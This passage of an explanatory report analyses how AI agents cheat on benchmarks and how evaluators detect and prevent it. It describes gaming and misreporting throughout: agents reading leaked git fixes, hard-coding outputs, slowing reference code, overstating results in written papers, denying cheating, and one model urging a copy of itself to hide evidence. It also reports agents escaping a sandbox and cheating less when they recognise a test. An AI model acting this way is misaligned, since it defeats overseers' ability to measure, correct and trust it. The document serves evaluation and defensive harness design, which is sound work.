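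A similar leak affected a published benchmark score in early 2026. IQuestLab had tested its programming model, IQuest-Coder-V1, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs reported on GitHub. Programmers usually manage such code with Git, which keeps the saved versions of a project in a hidden folder. Each task starts from the version that contains the bug, but if the folder still has later versions, an agent can display the human programmer's fix with a single command. IQuestLab hadn't removed the later versions, and its agent looked them up. The lab had published the transcripts of its runs, so outsiders could check what the agent had done.

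The developers of SWE-bench had made the same kind of mistake. They believed that their code hid the later history, discovered that it didn't, and patched the code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter setup, which removes all history after the date of the bug report. It also blocks network access, because an agent with an internet connection could download the fix from the public project.

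To check for this leak, a reviewer can list every saved version in the test environment and look for any newer than the bug report. They should also search the complete transcripts for commands that display the version history. Programmers often read earlier versions to find out when a bug appeared, so such a command isn't proof of an exploit. The reviewer should check whether the agent opened a version containing the fix.

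Agents may also look for answers outside the test machine. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A reviewer therefore needs the network logs as well as a list of the files on the machine.

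### How to score a run that used an exploit

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 honestly, fails 30 and gets a passing score on the other 20 through an exploit. Its success rate is 50% if the 20 count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 62.5% (50 / 80) if they are left out. None of these is necessarily the agent's real success rate, because it might have solved some of the 20 tasks without the exploit. Only closing the loophole and repeating those tasks would show how many it can solve.

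METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

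| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which is the cautious choice when judging a claimed gain. However, even 11.3 hours is too high if some exploits went undetected and counted as honest successes. Excluding the cheating runs was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

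OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, but METR states that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. The claim is easier to believe because the report does not flatter OpenAI.

### Which runs the agent reports

Machine-learning results vary from run to run because training involves random choices. Suppose a new method and the baseline both average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs. If an agent runs the new method 20 times and reports only the best run, the reported score will average about 71.9%. Compared with a single run of the baseline, the new method will appear about 1.9 points better on average, even though the two are equally good.

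This is the same selection effect as in a search over candidates, but noise matters more here because researchers often publish test improvements of only 1 or 2 points. To check such a gain, someone else should rerun the chosen version with several new random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and report the average. In the example, the expected average falls back to 70%.

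The reviewer also needs the logs of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones. Comparing the logs with the computing time used can reveal missing runs. If an agent submits logs for three two-hour runs but occupied the GPU for 40 hours, the reviewer should ask what happened in the other 34.

The follow-up papers that Lee and colleagues studied usually lacked such records. Each agent had to submit supporting files, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, training logs for every seed or a record of attempted work. In 128 of 135 submissions, the required files were missing or inadequate.

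Choosing the best version by its score on the test data causes a similar problem. Researchers normally hold out these data for the final measurement. If the agent uses them while developing its method, it can choose settings that happen to suit them, and the final score no longer predicts performance on new data. Lee and colleagues found this in 23 of the 135 papers. Repeating the measurement on the same data can't correct the problem, so the reviewer needs data that the agent has never had access to.

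An agent that reports an unfavorable result hasn't claimed a false gain. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when it used 80% of the data for fitting and 20% for testing, but did worse than the baseline when fitted to all the data. The agent couldn't fix the problem and described the method's failures in its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a weakness because the agent gave up before meeting the scientist's goals, but a reader of the paper would at least learn that the method hadn't met them.

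### Where the written report goes wrong

The measurements can be right and the report still claim too much. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI measured what share of the human method's improvement the agents recovered:

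share recovered = (agent's result - baseline) / (human method's result - baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain over the baseline and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If the baseline scored 50 points and the human method 60, the agents' methods would score 51.5 and 50.2. Both are improvements, but the second is so small that ordinary variation between runs could explain it. Owen and Bye's article, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", reports that the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

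Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data included the human method. They did better but didn't fully solve the task. An answer can therefore reach an agent through its training data as well as through the test environment, and a reviewer has to rule out both before crediting the agent with a discovery.

Epoch AI had a human result to compare with, but open research problems have none. Lee and colleagues, led from Carnegie Mellon University, therefore asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups, with the conditions included in their instructions. GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times, using the paper, the code and the logs. No submission met all the conditions, and 114 (84%) failed the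 integrity check.

Lee and colleagues sort the defects into seven groups, and one paper can have several. They don't separate faults in evaluation code from faults in the writing, so the last column is an inference from their descriptions:

| Defect | Papers | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 | Usually the report, sometimes the code |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Report |
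| False claims of completed work | 68 | Report |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Conduct of the experiment |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Report |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Report |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Code that produces the result |

Only the last group clearly involves code that returns a false result. Using held-out data in development can also inflate a score, but the code may calculate that score correctly. Together these two groups cover at most 25 papers. The largest group is harder to classify, because when a paper describes one measure and its code computes another, the mistake could be in either. Even so, most of the defects arose between the logs and the paper, so a better harness wouldn't have prevented them.

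The figure of 114 failures depends partly on a strict rule that failed any paper missing a single item in the integrity check. If 90% of the items had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21, and 104 would still have failed. A more serious concern is that GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents, and its own papers did best, with 11 of 15 passing. Lee and colleagues examine the judge's reliability, but the 114 failures were still decided by a language model. They cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalid results, so a failure rate this high isn't unusual.

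More computing time doesn't seem to help agents pass the integrity check. When Lee and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on different papers, longer runs passed no more of the check than shorter ones. The choice of model mattered much more, since six of the nine agents failed on all 15 papers.

To check a reported number, a reviewer has to trace it to the run that produced it. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers and a review standard under which reviewers compare each manuscript with its code, experiment logs and raw output. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines the same 135 papers as Lee and colleagues for misattributed numbers. A misattributed number can be a real measurement, so finding it in a log isn't enough. Suppose a log records an accuracy of 81% on the training data and 74% on the test data, and the paper reports 81% as the test result. A search of the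 log would find the 81%, so the reviewer would notice the mistake only by checking which data, settings and version of the code that number came from.

A convincing write-up can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct warning. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with built-in opportunities to cheat. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but peralice skimmed the model's own account of them and at first thought the grader was wrong. The model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. Reviewers should settle such disagreements from the code rather than the agent's description of it.

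### Asking the agent whether it cheated

In its 2025 work on reward hacking, METR monitored the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew users didn't want them to cheat and did so anyway. If so, clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent the cheating.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is less reliable than reading its transcripts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed misbehavior. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. An agent's admission can help a reviewer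 decide where to look, but its denial is very weak evidence that it didn't cheat.

Published cheating rates don't show whether a particular result is real either. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 25-scenario test by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, in which the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2's rate was 4.1% in that test, according to InternetUA, but averaged about 10% on the tasks that peralice used.

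The rate can also depend on whether a model has reason to think it is being tested. In one of peralice's environments, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and measured the change in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a model may cheat more in ordinary work than in a test it recognizes. METR has a related concern that if detected misbehavior becomes rarer in future models, it may be because they have learned to evade monitoring.

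## How often optimizers exploit the harness

Published rates of reward hacking in code optimization range from under 1% to over 70%. Much of the spread comes from researchers counting different things.

| Study | Rate | Counted among | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.9% | Fast kernels that had passed hidden tests | Agreement of two LLM judges and a human reviewer |
| Ishibashi and colleagues | 7.8% and 16.6% | Candidates in a search | A flag from a second model |
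| Lin and colleagues | 14.5% | Submissions | Rejection by runtime checks or an LLM judge |
| GSO | About 30% | Attempts | An LLM judge's verdict |
| Gallego | 30% | Kernels that had become faster | Loss of the gain on an unseen configuration |
| CUDA-L1 | 32.8% | Kernels, one per task | Work on an unrecorded stream |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | 73.8% | Optimization runs on KernelBench | A faster kernel that did not speed up training |

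Suppose an optimizer makes 40 attempts on each of ten tasks, and legitimate kernels never exceed 2x. On three of the tasks, the last ten attempts use an exploit that scores 100x. The exploit then appears in 30 of 400 attempts (7.5%), in the top-scoring kernels for three of ten tasks (30%), and in every speedup above 10x (100%). Someone judging a 100x speedup needs the last figure, but none of the rates in the table measures it.

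The rates also depend on earlier filtering. The 0.9% excludes failures that hidden tests had already removed, while GSO's 30% includes hacks that the ordinary tests stopped.

### Gains on a proxy and gains in use

The 73.8% figure comes from four researchers at Weco AI, a company that builds optimizing agents. The same four (Zhao and colleagues) later wrote *SpecBench*, which reprints the earlier study as an appendix and describes it as a previous version of the work. The figures may therefore appear under either title, but the main *SpecBench* experiment used different tasks and a different measure.

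In the earlier study, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 43 KernelBench tasks and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. Each run lasted 100 steps. The agent saw only a public proxy score, and the researchers scored its work on a private measure as well:

| | Public proxy | Private measure |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Speedup of the kernel on its own | Speed of training a whole model that uses the kernel |
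| ALE-Bench | Score on a few test cases | Score on the full hidden set |

A run counted as reward hacking if its public score improved and its private score didn't. For kernels, this meant that the public speedup was above 1.0x and the kernel either failed the private test or had a private speedup of 1.0x or less.

The researchers compared a plain agent with four that used "retrospection", in which the model sometimes reviewed the history of its search, judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and passed any warning on to later prompts. Three did this after a random 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and the fourth did it whenever the public score reached a new best. Three trials of every combination come to 1,935 runs on KernelBench and 450 on ALE-Bench.

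| Agent | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| Review after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| Review after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Review after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| Review after each new best | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The overall rates of 73.8% for KernelBench and 46.8% for ALE-Bench combine results from all five agents. Retrospection had no consistent effect. The agent with the lowest rate on KernelBench had the highest on ALE-Bench, and there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps would help with kernels when reviewing 10% or 20% did not.

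The models' ranking also varied by benchmark. With the plain agent, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%). The ALE-Bench figures are rough, with margins of up to 19 percentage points, because they come from only ten problems.

The study's best-known result is that the hacking rate on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers suggest that early steps find most of the legitimate gains and later ones increasingly produce exploits. But the rate is a share of all tasks, and a task can't count as hacking until the agent has found a kernel that looks faster. Suppose three quarters of apparent gains fail to transfer, however long the search runs. If 35% of tasks show an apparent gain after 10 steps and 77% do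 after 100, the hacking rate still rises from about 26% to 58%. To show that longer searches produce a larger share of false gains, the researchers would need the rate among tasks with an apparent gain.

The paper also describes these two percentages sometimes as the share of tasks with only a proxy gain and sometimes as the difference between the public and private success rates. That may be why the 57.8% after 100 steps is lower than the 73.8% for complete runs, which also had 100 steps.

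### Exploits or ordinary overfitting?

On ALE-Bench, the researchers equate reward hacking with overfitting to the public test cases. The harness scores the program correctly on those cases, but the program does worse on others. A human contestant who tuned a program on the same few cases could get the same result.

The KernelBench rate probably mixes exploits with honest kernels that didn't help in training. There are several ways for an honest kernel to count as a hack:

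- It may do too small a part of the work. If an operation takes 1% of training time and a kernel makes it 1.5x faster, training speeds up by only about 0.3%. Timing noise can easily hide a gain that small and put the result below 1.0x.
- It may lack a backward pass, which training needs but the KernelBench tasks don't ask for. The paper lists disabled gradients as an example of an exploit.
- It may be specialized to the shape in the task, which the training program may not use.

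The size of the gaps between public and private gains also suggests that very large false speedups were rare. The paper's gap is the public gain minus the private one, so a kernel with a speedup of 2.0x on its own and 1.1x in training has a gap of 0.9. Over 129 plain-agent runs per model, the average gap was 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.96 for GPT-5.1-Codex. If these are plain averages, a single false 100x speedup would add 99 / 129, or about 0.77, enough to account for most or all of a model's gap. Smaller exploits, such as lowering the precision, could still have been common.

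*SpecBench* gives better evidence on how to interpret such gaps, because Zhao and colleagues also sorted the programs by how they failed. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, a program handled each feature separately but failed when a test combined them. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues write that this failure was not deliberate, though they still count it in their measure of reward hacking.

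The clearest exploit was a C compiler that recognized the visible test programs and looked up their outputs in a 2,900-line table instead of compiling them. The agent had built the table by running those programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

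A gap between visible and hidden scores can also arise without an exploit, as it did with a third compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this compiler under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. About half of the hidden *SpecBench* tests for this task came from the same collection, but nobody had optimized the compiler for *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs, which the standard collection doesn't include.

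The 73.8% figure is therefore a useful warning that kernels that run faster in isolation often won't speed up training. It is a poor estimate of how often agents exploit a harness, and the true rate is probably much lower.

### How one exploit spreads through a run

Counting attempts has a different problem, because a single discovered exploit can recur in dozens of attempts. Hari and colleagues gave each agent 40 attempts at each of 59 problems. They labelled an exploit "original" when it first appeared and "inherited" when a later attempt carried it over. Inherited exploits made up a larger share of the total for stronger models, and Hari and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't return to legitimate methods once it has found a shortcut. They chart the inherited shares but don't give the percentages.

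The same share of excluded attempts can correspond to very different shares of affected problems. One GPT-5.2 agent made 40 attempts at each of 59 problems, and 306 of its 2,360 attempts (13%) failed the review and were excluded. If those exclusions were concentrated on as few problems as possible, they would affect eight problems, or 14%. If they were spread evenly, they would affect all 59.

Inheritance also makes it hard to tell whether a countermeasure works. Hari and colleagues repeated their GPT-5-mini experiments with instructions not to game the benchmark or rely only on PyTorch. Over four versions of the agent, attempts that only called PyTorch fell from 536 to 95, but attempts flagged for gaming rose from 97 to 126. For one version, flagged attempts rose from 50 to 95. Two problems on which the agent found an exploit early could account for that whole increase, so the results don't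 show that the instructions increased gaming, only that they didn't reliably prevent it.

### Models too weak for the task

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write CUDA kernels. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Sometimes it wrote a broken kernel and added code that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed.

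They explain this by the model's weakness. A wrong kernel earned nothing, while a correct one earned 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy of the reference, with a speedup of 1.0x, earned 1.3. The training method compares 16 answers to the same task and reinforces each according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation

If the model can't solve the task, 15 answers might earn 0 and the one copy might earn 1.3. The average is then 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.31, which gives the copy an advantage of about 3.9. Shrinking the reward for copying wouldn't reduce this advantage, because the average and the standard deviation would shrink in proportion.

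A stronger model might give eight honest answers with a speedup of 1.5x, one copy and seven failures. Each honest answer then earns 1.8, and the average across all 16 answers is 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The copy's advantage falls to about 0.4, compared with 0.9 for each honest answer. Training still reinforces copying, but much less than before and less than it reinforces honest kernels.

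Baronio and colleagues reduced the problem, but didn't eliminate it, by switching to a model with 32 billion parameters. On tasks with several operations, the larger model wrote kernels for the easy ones and left the one that needed the most computation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The arithmetic behind the explanation is convincing, but the paper gives no rates for either model. The exploits it describes fake the use of a custom kernel, which can't produce a false hundredfold speedup.

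### Do stronger models exploit more?

In *SpecBench*, all of the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the weaker ones, as ranked by a general knowledge test, failed more of the hidden tests. Most of the failures were features that didn't work together, so this mainly shows that weaker models write less reliable programs, rather than that they exploit tests more often.

Hari and colleagues found the opposite when they looked for exploits in the code. They compare 306 exclusions for GPT-5.2 with 113 for GPT-5-mini, but the two agents wrote their kernels in different languages. The 113 also matches the number of GPT-5-mini attempts that only called PyTorch, and that agent had only 9 flags for gaming. Flags for gaming give a better comparison. GPT-5.2 received 104 to 139 flags per version of the agent just for returning constant or stored outputs, whereas no version of GPT-5-mini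 received more than 50 flags for gaming of any kind in the original experiments. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard software is consistent with this.

These results are compatible if the rate depends on both the task and the exploit. Any model can copy the reference, and a weak one gains most from doing so because it has no better answer. It takes skill to work out that a long calculation always gives the same result, so strong models use that kind of exploit more often. A stronger model may stop using crude exploits and start using subtle ones, which are harder to detect and more likely to produce a large speedup.

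The problem seems to get worse for every model as tasks get longer. In *SpecBench*, the gap at the 90th percentile (a gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed) grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agent visible tests that combined several features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

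### A lower rate after self-improvement

The software around the model can also change how often an optimizer exploits the harness. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another, an optimizer. The system kept a rewrite only if the new optimizer's solutions scored better on data that the optimizer couldn't see. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

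The researchers then tested four optimizers on KernelBench, which had played no part in choosing the rewrites. They put the resulting kernels into training programs for a language model and two kinds of image model, which gave 38 pairs of a kernel and a program. The number of pairs follows from the published percentages:

| Optimizer | Rate | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rewrite | 55% | 21 |
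| Best of the first half of the run | 39% | 15 |
| Final version | 32% | 12 |
| Weco's human-engineered agent | 39% | 15 |

The drop from 21 pairs to 12 is suggestive, but it comes from a single line of agents. The difference of three pairs between the final version and the human-engineered agent could easily be due to chance.

These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 73.8%, even though the two studies share authors and a general design. The runs had 20 steps instead of 100 and used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. The definition of reward hacking also changed to cover pairs in which the kernel's isolated speedup exceeded 1.02x and either less than half of it remained in training or the kernel crashed there. It isn't clear whether "half" refers to the speedup or to the gain above 1x. A kernel that is 2x faster alone and makes training 1.05x faster keeps more than half of the speedup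 but only a twentieth of the gain.

The rate is again a share of all pairs, so an optimizer that found fewer apparent speedups would have a lower rate. Srikanth and colleagues don't report how many pairs had an isolated speedup, so this remains a possible explanation.

It is unclear which rewrites lowered the rate. Each time the final optimizer prompts the model for code, it reminds the model that a hidden test will score its work and that it should prefer robust solutions. Another addition was meant to keep the optimizer from choosing candidates that scored high by luck, but a replay of the test runs showed that it never changed the choice.

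How the system accepted rewrites may matter more. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current optimizer on the visible scores but lost on the hidden ones, so a system that used only the visible scores would have preferred them. The lower rate may therefore be a benefit of selecting on hidden tests. It provides little evidence about stronger models, because all of the optimizers used the same model.

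## Repairing the harness and correcting the claim

Once someone finds an exploit, the developers have to repair the harness, because the next search is likely to find the same flaw. They also have to correct any results they published using the faulty version.

### Six repairs in working order

The order of the repairs matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. Hidden tests, for example, offer little protection if the candidate can rewrite the grading code.

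Developers should start by running the candidate and the reference in separate processes. In a shared process, a candidate can raise its speedup by slowing the reference. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) describes a program that searched Python's memory for the reference and made it perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed call. The harness reported a speedup of 93,862x. Another exploit switches TF32 on while the candidate runs and off afterwards, so the reference runs with the slower setting. Separate processes prevent both exploits. They also keep the reference's leftover answer out of the memory that PyTorch reuses for the candidate, provided the harness doesn't copy the answer into the candidate's process before the candidate has finished. Running them separately adds some start-up time and requires moving outputs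 between processes.

The next repair is to clear GPU memory and caches. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over, so PyTorch can't give that block to the candidate. This protects only the final output, so a reference that produces the answer twice still leaves a copy in freed memory. Filling all free memory with NaN before each trial would expose a candidate that relies on leftover values, because any output element it didn't write would be NaN and fail the comparison.

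Clearing the on-chip cache takes little time. Lin and colleagues overwrite 256 MB before each timed run, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds on a GPU that moves 8 trillion bytes per second. The bigger drawback is that clearing the cache makes the test less realistic. In a complete program, a kernel's input is often already in the cache because the previous kernel has just written it there.

The harness should then draw new inputs after the candidate's code is final, using a random seed the code can't predict. This defeats stored answers. The harness also has to record the seed so that others can reproduce a failure. New random numbers don't help when the answer barely depends on them. Suppose a task asks for the average squared difference between two arrays of a billion random numbers between 0 and 1. The expected value is 1/6, and the result for any given pair of arrays typically differs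 from that by about 0.000006, far less than a tolerance of 0.0001. A candidate can therefore pass by returning 1/6 without reading the arrays. Zhong and colleagues list published exploits of this kind for three loss functions in KernelBench. Randomizing the range of the inputs as well would expose them.

The timer, the comparison code and the expected answers should be kept where the candidate can't change them. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a working AI framework and times the framework's responses from a separate process. The measured interval covers work on any thread or stream, so hidden work either lengthens it or finishes too late and corrupts the output. This method is less sensitive, because a faster kernel may barely change the whole framework's response time.

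The harness also has to confirm that the candidate's own kernel did the work. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only when it observes that kernel running on the chip. *KernelGenBench* (2026) runs a candidate normally, replaces its kernel with one that does nothing, and runs it again. If the outputs are identical, the kernel contributed nothing. This test catches kernels whose output the program ignores, which the static check used by Tehrani and colleagues misses. Memory must be cleared between the runs, because a legitimate kernel's first output could otherwise remain in the reused array and cause the harness to flag the kernel wrongly.

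The next step is to use hidden tests that give the optimizer no feedback, because otherwise it will favor solutions that pass those tests too. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents improve other agents' software, runs its final tests only after the agent has settled on its last version and never shows the agent the results.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested how reliably hidden tests catch hacks. It gave three coding agents 145 programming problems each and hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. Nine programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Five of these were hacks or crude shortcuts, and the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts passed both sets of tests. An LLM judge that read the code did better than the hidden tests, and combining the two improved detection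 very little.

The same experiment gives a reason to correct faulty tests before adding new ones. Nine further problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts on those problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the sound ones.

### The hacker-fixer loop

The last repair is to attack the harness before trusting it. In June 2026 Zhong and colleagues described a way to automate this. They first measured how many of 1,968 existing tasks, drawn from five benchmarks for command-line agents, were vulnerable. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests without solving the tasks or seeing the test code. At least one attempt succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), according to an LLM judge. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false positives. Because the models were told to cheat,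 the 16% does not measure how often agents exploit tasks unprompted.

One task asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed it by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text, by installing empty packages with the right names, or by starting a dummy process that looked like the display server. Blocking one of these leaves the others open, so Zhong and colleagues repair each task in a loop:

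1. A "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" model studies the successful exploit and changes the test code to block it.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the change stays. If not, the fixer tries again.

The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails three times in a row. For most of the run, the hacker can read the test code, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

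The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as hacker and fixer, then tested the repaired harnesses against stronger models. Some attacks followed published descriptions of exploits, and in others the attacker had to find its own:

| Test | Original harness | Repaired harness |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% succeed | 0% |
| KernelBench, own exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% succeed | 0% |
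| KernelBench, own exploits, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% succeed | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% accepted | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% succeed | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, own exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% succeed | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% accepted | 65% |

When the loop finished, the KernelBench harness blocked every attack but also rejected every honest solution. The fixers had disabled the PyTorch function that candidates normally use to load custom CUDA code. This went undetected because the researchers, to save money, had used the reference program as the solver, and it never calls that function. Zhong and colleagues then showed the fixer one of the rejected honest solutions, and the fixer relaxed two defenses. Acceptance of honest solutions rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and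 all the attacks still failed. A harness that rejects everything also blocks every exploit, so developers should always report how many honest solutions their harness accepts.

An attack on KernelBench counted as successful only if it produced a measured speedup of at least 12x. The 0% success rate therefore shows that the repairs stopped false speedups of that size, but a false 3x speedup would have counted as a failed attack.

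Reading the test code made a large difference. A hacker with access to that code wrote the program that slowed the reference, and no model found the exploit in 49 attempts on the same task without access. Sharing repairs also helped, because all the KernelBench tasks use the same harness. The version that the researchers tested for the first task contained contributions from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself. The project cost about $5,000 in model fees and used eight H200 GPUs for about 48 hours. A benchmark's developers can probably afford that, but someone checking a single kernel can't justify it.

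### KernelGuard

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes defenses used in live competitions. People and coding agents submitted kernels for AMD GPUs to KernelBot, a platform whose evaluation code is public. KernelGuard checks submissions with expert-written static rules for known exploits, a hardware-limit check that flags run times too fast for the hardware, and an LLM judge that can use tools to look for other exploits. When the judge flags an exploit with high confidence, the developers turn the finding into a new rule, which takes almost no compute to run and which people can inspect.

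Over 32 days, the share of the platform's submissions that were hacks fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. At the old rate, the later period would have had about 1,410 hacks.

The abstract gives no rates for missed exploits or false alarms, so the fall is hard to interpret. Competitors may have stopped cheating once the platform began to reject their hacks, or they may have moved to exploits that KernelGuard doesn't recognize. KernelGuard's public release contains the rule-based detector and offers a strict setting that catches more exploits, though such a setting normally produces more false alarms too.

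Static rules for detecting cheating can produce many false positives. *FrogNano* (2026) describes using such rules to search 2,499 runs of a coding agent. The rules flagged 546 runs, and an LLM judge confirmed cheating in 31 of them (5.7%). The others included ordinary debugging and the addition of legitimate tests. Rules this broad are useful for choosing which runs a judge should read, but not for rejecting candidates automatically.

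### Prompts and withheld inputs

Telling a model not to cheat takes less work than any of these repairs, and it helps, but how much varies widely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used coding problems with corrupted tests that no legitimate solution can pass. A prompt based on a specification of how the model should behave reduced hacking to 2%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-copies of the test data among the training data. A prompt about valid results lowered the hacking rate by only 6 percentage points, from above 50%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles. Stricter instructions lowered the rate for every model, but by less than the researchers had expected.

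The difference may arise because a corrupted test makes it obvious that passing means cheating, whereas an agent can benefit from duplicated data without noticing the problem.

Even a 2% exploit rate is too high for an optimizer that keeps its best result, because it gives about a 55% chance that at least one of 40 independent attempts uses an exploit. A prompt can therefore reduce the number of exploits and still leave one as the winning result. Tam and colleagues give their agents five integrity rules, one of which allows kernels to specialize to the declared shapes, but not to particular input values, memory addresses or random seeds. The researchers write that such instructions "are not treated as enforcement mechanisms". The prompt can only discourage exploits before the code is written, while the static and runtime checks examine the finished code and prevent any candidate that fails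 from becoming the best attempt. The prompt is still useful because the agents save lessons for later attempts, and the rules discourage them from saving an exploit as a lesson.

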